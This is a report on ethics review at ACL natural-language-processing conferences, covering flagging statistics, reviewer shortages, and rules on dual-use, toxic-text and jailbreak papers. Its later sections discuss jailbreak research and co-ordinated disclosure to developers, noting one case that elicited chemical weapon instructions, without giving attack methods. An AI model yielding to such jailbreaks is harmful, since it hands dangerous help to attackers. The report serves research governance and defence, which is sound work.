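The chairs filled in the columns differently, so small differences between rows mean little. At ACL-IJCNLP 2021, the chairs used standard text for the 110 of 195 reviewed papers that had common problems, so at most 85 received a review written from scratch. The chairs recommended rejecting two papers but entered a zero because both had already failed on technical grounds. ACL 2024's 51 conditional acceptances include papers with minor issues. At EMNLP 2022, by contrast, the chairs entered 15 papers and separately mentioned another 29 that they accepted with comments, without checking whether the authors acted on the comments.

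Some rows outside this selection are harder to interpret. The EMNLP 2021 chairs entered 76 reviews but 145 conditional acceptances, so either they set conditions for papers that had no ethics review or the columns mean something else. The EMNLP 2023 chairs entered two rejections but remarked that no paper was ultimately rejected for ethics reasons. For ACL 2022, NAACL 2022, ACL 2023 and NAACL 2024, the table lists ethics chairs but no counts.

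As of July 2026, it also had no rows for EMNLP 2025, ACL 2026 or EMNLP 2026. The program chairs thanked their ethics chairs in ACL's *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2025) and ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026), but didn't say how many papers were flagged or reviewed. EMNLP 2025 and ACL 2026 were among the largest conferences the ACL has held, with 8,174 and 12,148 submissions respectively.

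The clearest change is the drop in flags. Reviewers and area chairs flagged roughly 8% of submissions to the annual meeting in 2024, as at NAACL 2021, but only 3% in 2025. Over the same year, the share of flagged papers that went on to an ethics review rose from 14% to 59%. The 2024 flagging rate assumes about 4,800 submissions, a figure calculated from the 8,360 submissions in 2025 (ACL, *The 63rd Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, 2025) and the 73% increase on the previous year (ACL, *2025Q1 Minutes (public version)*, 2025).

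The flagging guidelines may have contributed to this by reducing false flags, but they came out in February 2024, and EMNLP later that year still had 369 flags, of which only a fifth led to a review. According to its changelog, ACL Rolling Review also rewrote its instructions for reviewers in October 2024 and improved the review form in February 2025, and either change could have had the same effect. The ethics chairs of 2025 may also have been more willing to send papers for review. They recorded that 24 papers had "no real issues" and 68 had minor ones, together 60% of the papers they had reviewed.

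Rejections remain rare. ACL 2025 had ten, about one in 840 submissions, and some of those papers might have been rejected anyway, because the column can also include papers with scientific faults. Conditional acceptances are more common but still unusual. LREC (2026), a conference on language resources that does its reviewing outside ARR, accepted 28 of its 944 papers (3%) on condition that their authors resolved ethical questions. ACL 2025's 36 conditional acceptances were just over 1% of the 3,091 papers in its main track and Findings. The rate may be higher at LREC because it attracts more papers that release new data about people.

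### Finding enough reviewers

In its recommendations, the ACL estimates that about 4% of submissions have had a full ethics review, advises organisers to plan for 5%, and assumes that each reviewer handles 2.5 papers. For 5,000 submissions, that means 80 reviewers for 200 papers at 4%, or 100 reviewers for 250 papers at 5%. But the same passage also gives a formula for the number of reviewers, 0.02X/2.5 to 0.03X/2.5 for X submissions, which is based on only 2% to 3% of papers needing a review. For 5,000 submissions, it gives 40 to 60 reviewers.

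The lower estimate fits recent conferences better. NAACL 2021 sent nearly 6% of its submissions to ethics reviewers, but ACL 2024 sent about 1.2% and ACL 2025 about 1.8%. At ACL 2025's rate, a conference with 5,000 submissions would send 92 papers to ethics review and need 37 reviewers, or 74 if each paper got two reviews. A conference that followed the formula and then adopted the handbook's two reviews per paper could still have too few reviewers.

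ACL 2026 had 171 ethics reviewers. Even at the 4% rate, the 10,518 submissions in its main ARR cycle would have needed 168. However, fewer people may have written reviews, because the reviewing system carries everyone who has served before into each new cycle, and the ACL warns chairs that many may not be available. On its page for reviewers, the ACL Ethics Committee writes that "we are sorely lacking in enough manpower" and asks readers to volunteer after working through some case studies. Recruitment can also run late. Organisers were still looking for ethics reviewers for ACL 2025 after they had a count of its submissions.

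More reviewers would not have solved the problem at EACL in March 2026. The conference had one ethics chair, Nedjma Ousidhoum, and a "particularly compressed timeline", in the words of the general chair in ACL's *19th Conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026). In a remark in the ACL's table, Ousidhoum wrote that the first meeting with the program chairs took place after authors had received their decisions. Until then, Ousidhoum had worked mainly with Mager at ARR, and the program chairs had been unable to answer some of Ousidhoum's questions. At the meeting, the program chairs reported that they had not accepted any papers conditionally.

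Volunteers reviewed 49 papers for ethics. Ousidhoum, who was in charge of ethics at the conference, thought some area chairs and senior area chairs might have taken these reviews into account, but could not tell whether the reviews had affected any decisions. The zeros in EACL's row may therefore reflect poor communication more than an absence of serious problems.

The ACL had already recommended most of what EACL lacked. It advises conferences to appoint ethics chairs early enough to help set the review schedule, reserve at least two to three weeks for ethics review, and stop accepting flags after a fixed date. It also advises organisers to agree in advance on how much ARR's ethics chairs will do for each conference. Better software would help too, because ethics chairs track flagged papers in spreadsheets and have not been notified automatically when a review arrives. These measures would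 get the reviews to the program chairs on time. The ACL could also require program chairs to record a decision on each ethics recommendation before they notify authors, to make sure someone reads the reviews.

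## Rules for dual-use, toxicity and jailbreak papers, 2022 to 2026

Ethics reviewers follow the same procedure for every flagged paper, but some papers carry risks that need more specific guidance. A reader might misuse the research, or quoted text might distress the people who handle it. A paper on jailbreaks (inputs that make a language model produce output its developer trained it to refuse) might also help attackers before the developer can respond.

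### Dual use

The European Union defines dual-use technology as technology with both civilian and military applications. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) thought this definition fitted only some NLP research. They defined dual use as deliberately harming people with code, data or models whose creators meant no harm, such as by using posts collected for hate-speech research to train a model that writes abuse.

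Their definition excludes accidental harm, such as a translation system that reproduces gender stereotypes. It also excludes research whose main purpose is harmful, such as predicting whether offenders will reoffend, so it would not cover the prison-term paper.

Kaffee and colleagues also count "violence" as harm but exclude "sanction", meaning penalties that people in power consider justified. This distinction is hard to apply. A government that used a classifier to find and jail its critics under its own laws would presumably call the jailing a sanction, yet the researchers clearly worry about government surveillance and ask about it in their checklist.

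ACL Rolling Review uses the term "dual use" more broadly, for problems with the "intended or potential applications of the research". Its ethics reviewers can therefore object to work whose main purpose is harmful without showing that anyone would misuse it. They can cite three sections of the ACL Code of Ethics: 1.1 (contributing to society and human well-being), 1.2 (avoiding harm) and 2.5 (evaluating computer systems thoroughly, including their risks).

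In ARR's examples under these sections, the authors have not considered possible harms or discussed how to reduce them, so they could often satisfy a reviewer by adding a discussion. In one of ARR's model reviews, however, the reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm from the system that would reveal people's sexuality. According to the reviewer, the authors can at most promise not to release their model, data and code. That would make misuse harder, but a published paper would still explain how to build the system.

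Kaffee and colleagues based their definition of dual use and a proposed checklist on an online survey of NLP researchers and practitioners, which ran from April to June 2022. Of the 256 participants, 48 completed it. Among those 48, 77% thought dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, 31.8% said they took no steps. The most common precaution, at 22.7%, was to choose tasks that seemed unlikely to be misused.

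These figures date from before ChatGPT. They probably overstate how much the field cared, because people who already worried about misuse were more likely to finish a survey about it. Still, one respondent wrote, "Please don't ruin science." Only four respondents worked outside Europe and North America.

The researchers proposed adding eight questions to existing checklists such as ARR's. Authors would report whether they had stated the intended use of their code, data or models, and whether anyone could use these for surveillance or military purposes, or to oppress or manipulate people. They would also report whether they had used any resources to limit misuse, whether their institution had trained them on dual use, and whether its ethics board had reviewed the work for dual use.

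ACL Rolling Review (ARR) did not add these questions to the checklist it used for EMNLP 2025, where A2 was the only question on risk. Its guidance on A2 mentions dual use and adversarial attacks, and suggests precautions such as restricting access to a model or presenting defences alongside an attack. But an author can answer "not applicable" without reading the guidance. Authors would be less likely to overlook surveillance if the form asked about it directly.

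Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that researchers who study attacks on language models would answer "yes" to most of the longer list's questions about misuse. So would anyone who builds a general-purpose language model. Yes-or-no answers cannot separate a slight risk from a serious one, so reviewers would still need an explanation. Many researchers in the United States would also answer "no" to the question about ethics boards, because such effects are outside a board's remit there.

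### Toxic and hateful text

Harmful text can hurt people even if nobody misuses it. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) classifies these harms in three ways.

"Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research" classifies harm in three ways. The first is by type, such as hate speech, misinformation or negative stereotypes. The second is by whether the researchers sought the harmful text. A team studying hate speech expects to find it and can prepare its students. A team that downloads millions of web pages to train a translation system will come across similar posts without looking for them, and may have made no preparations. The third is by who is affected: the people the text describes, those who work with it, and those who read or review the paper.

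Kirk and colleagues recommend that researchers who seek out harmful text explain the risks to everyone involved, check in with them regularly, limit how much they have to read, offer psychological support, and hold a debriefing. Programmers, for example, can read less of it by building and testing their code on dummy text and loading the real posts only to train the model.

They also devised HarmCheck, a short documentation standard that authors can attach to a paper. It has five parts, which the hate-speech team might complete as follows.

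| Part | What authors describe | The hate-speech team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of harm protocol | Who was at risk and how the team protected them | Students received a warning, worked in short sessions and could stop |
| Preview | Content warnings | A warning appears at least a page before the first hateful post |
| Distance | How readers can tell quotations from the authors' own views | Quoted posts are in grey type with a visible label |
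| Disclaim (optional) | Corrections of false claims, and where the text came from | A note corrects a false statistic about migrants in one post |
| Respect | How the authors protected the dignity and privacy of people in the data | Placeholders replace slurs, and the team removed usernames |

Since June 2024, *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) has allowed harmful text at ACL venues only if it is legal in the United States, is relevant to the paper's technical content, improves the explanation, follows Kirk and colleagues' guidelines, and comes after a warning that gives readers a chance to avoid it. This makes the guidelines compulsory, although Kirk and colleagues did not want HarmCheck to become a compliance form. The venues include the conferences, their workshops, two journals and ARR. Leon Derczynski co-wrote both the guidelines and the policy.

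The policy does not require a HarmCheck statement, and it is unclear how much of the guidance is binding. Content warnings are cheap, but Kirk and colleagues admit that in-house counselling may be too expensive for an average laboratory, and suggest referring people to campus or public services instead. It would be unreasonable to reject a paper because its authors could not pay for a counsellor, but a reviewer could fairly ask what they did instead.

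Under the current policy, researchers also breach scientific integrity if they study human participants without oversight from an available ethics board. Authors without access to a board must justify their safeguards. The policy is stricter than the checklist, where ARR accepts a reasoned "no" to the question about ethics approval. If the students who label the posts count as participants, a team that ignored its university's board could satisfy the checklist and still breach the policy.

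A sensitive topic such as misinformation does not justify an ethics review by itself. Alikhani and Prabhakaran say a review may be justified if the work risks traumatising annotators or involves working with a marginalised community, such as a linguistic minority. Kirk and colleagues' advice is useful here because it gives the ethics reviewer specific precautions to look for.

### Telling developers before publication

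Cybersecurity researchers who find a flaw in a product usually tell the vendor first and give it time to respond before they publish, a practice called co-ordinated disclosure. Attackers can move quickly once a flaw is public. Lent and colleagues cite a security company's report that attackers used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure.

NLP researchers appear not to have adopted co-ordinated disclosure. Lent, Derczynski and colleagues examined 80 papers on attacks and defences from the ACL's online archive, published between 2019 and 2024. None reported a co-ordinated disclosure, and 41 did not discuss ethics. Some authors may have contacted a developer without mentioning it, and many had no obvious reason to, because they attacked small models they had trained themselves. But the papers on commercial models did not report any disclosure either. Outside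 their sample, Lent and colleagues found a better example in a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others, who reported a weakness to OpenAI and published only after the company had reduced the risk.

The ACL's Publication Ethics Committee writes the policy, and the ACL Executive Committee approves it. Aoife Cahill, Derczynski and Kokil Jaidka have been the committee's co-chairs since 2024. The version Cahill and colleagues wrote in June 2024 had no rule on disclosure. In early 2025, they proposed one to balance transparency against letting developers address weaknesses before the public learned of them, according to ACL's *2025Q1 Reports* (2025). The rule took effect on 25 April 2025 and does not apply to work published before then.

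Under the rule, papers that describe new ways to make a model or other technology behave in an unintended and potentially harmful manner "may only be published at ACL venues as part of co-ordinated disclosure". Cahill and colleagues limit the rule to specific, previously unpublished adversarial techniques that elicit a harm. Authors must try to contact the developers and then wait at least 30 days before publishing the weakness anywhere, including on a preprint server. The wait can overlap with peer review. Authors must also record whom they contacted, how and when, and the date of any reply.

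Consider three invented papers.

**A team measures how often five chatbots produce toxic text in response to ordinary prompts.** The rule does not apply, even if the rates are high, because the team used no adversarial technique. If the paper quotes the toxic text, the conditions on harmful content still apply.

**Another team tests a published jailbreak on ten newer models.** The rule doesn't cover this paper either, because the technique is already public. That is reasonable if the developers know about the jailbreak, but some may not know that it works on their latest model. The team could still warn them, though the ACL does not require it.

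A third team discovers a new attack and notifies the developer on 10 March. The rule applies, so the team must wait until 9 April to publish, though it can submit the paper for review before then. Posting a preprint on 20 March would break the rule, even if the conference proceedings do not appear until November. Authors could easily miss this, because since February 2024 ACL Rolling Review has allowed them to post preprints at any time.

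Organisers can set stricter terms. The organisers of the student research workshop at IJCNLP-AACL 2025, an Asia-Pacific conference, mentioned jailbreaks by name in their *Author Guidelines* (2025). They told authors to contact developers before submission and to document the process in the paper's ethical considerations section. The ACL does not specify where authors should keep this record. Under the workshop's rules, the third team could not have submitted its paper on 9 March and notified the developer the next day.

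### Where the rule is hard to apply

The rule works best when one company runs a model on its own servers and can change it for every user at once. Much NLP research uses open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer can release a safer version but cannot recall existing copies. Even a company that controls its model may not be able to fix it quickly, because some weaknesses would require expensive retraining. A month's notice is still useful in such cases if the developer warns users or adds a filter, although the weakness will remain.

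Lent and colleagues recommend giving developers 60 to 90 days. The ACL's 30-day minimum is easier to fit into a conference schedule, and authors can wait longer if the developer needs more time. But under the policy, a developer can't insist on three months. The ACL asks for a "reasonable but limited" period without explaining when 30 days would be too short.

For small developers, Lent and colleagues suggest emailing the model's authors or opening an issue on the site that hosts it. Email is safer because issues are often public, and a detailed one could reveal the weakness before the 30 days are over. Researchers who can't find a private address could open an issue to ask for one, leaving out the details.

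Many attacks work on models from several companies, and researchers usually test as many models as they can. Each developer then needs its own message and its own entry in the record. If the third team contacted a second company on 24 March, waiting until 23 April would be prudent, although the policy does not specify how to count the days when notices go out on different dates. It is also unclear whether authors must notify developers whose models they did not test but probably have the same weakness.

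AI developers may not be ready to receive reports of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. Barton-Cooper works for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

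The ACL's rule works fairly well when a developer does not reply, because authors have to attempt contact and wait but do not need an answer or the developer's permission. An ignored email would therefore satisfy the rule, although it would not make anyone safer.

Non-disclosure agreements are a more serious obstacle for authors. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements not to publish their findings without permission. Researchers who report an attack this way could do what the ACL wants and still be unable to publish the paper. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model has no such agreement, though participants must agree the timing of publication with the company.

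Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would assess a jailbreak, notify every affected developer at once, and help the researcher publish after a limited delay. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to an established centre for co-ordinating fixes to software vulnerabilities. If developers co-operate, authors could send one report instead of reporting to each developer separately. The ACL would then need to decide whether notifying a clearing house counts as contacting the developers.

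The policy's wording is also a problem. Its opening sentence makes co-ordinated disclosure a condition of publication, but under a later point, papers without any documentation of disclosure "may be in breach". The two are consistent if disclosure is compulsory and the documentation is only evidence of it. Authors who had notified a developer but forgotten to mention it could then produce their emails when asked. The looser wording also lets the committee excuse authors who had nobody to contact, for example because the developer had closed down. The policy would be better if it stated these exceptions, since authors cannot tell in advance how lenient the committee will be.

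### Complaints and penalties

Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the Publication Ethics Committee. *Process for ACL Publication Ethics Review* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) describes the procedure. The co-chairs decide whether to investigate the complaint, and the accused authors have two weeks to respond. At least three committee members then examine the evidence and reach a provisional decision, which the authors can contest. The ACL Executive Committee votes on any penalty and hears appeals.

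The ACL can reprimand authors, require revisions to a paper, or remove it from the archive. It can also ban authors from submitting to or reviewing for ACL venues for one to five years. For a jailbreak paper, the threat of a ban probably matters most, because revising or removing the paper after publication would not make the attack secret again.

There appear to be no public reports of the ACL enforcing the disclosure rule. The ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025) mentions that the Executive and the committee handled "three cases of problematic papers" but does not describe them. Investigations are confidential, and Cahill and colleagues specify that decisions appear on the ACL's wiki only in anonymous form, so outsiders might not hear of a minor case.

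Researchers also do not seem to have published any objections to the rule. When ACL announced the original policy, it hoped the document would be uncontroversial because it mostly recorded what the community already did. But co-ordinated disclosure was not an established custom among NLP researchers, so the lack of objections may only mean that few authors have noticed the rule. The committee has been asking organisers to link to its policy from their submission pages. ARR's call for papers links to the policy for its rules on authorship and reused text, but neither the call nor the guidance for the Responsible NLP checklist mentions that authors must notify developers.
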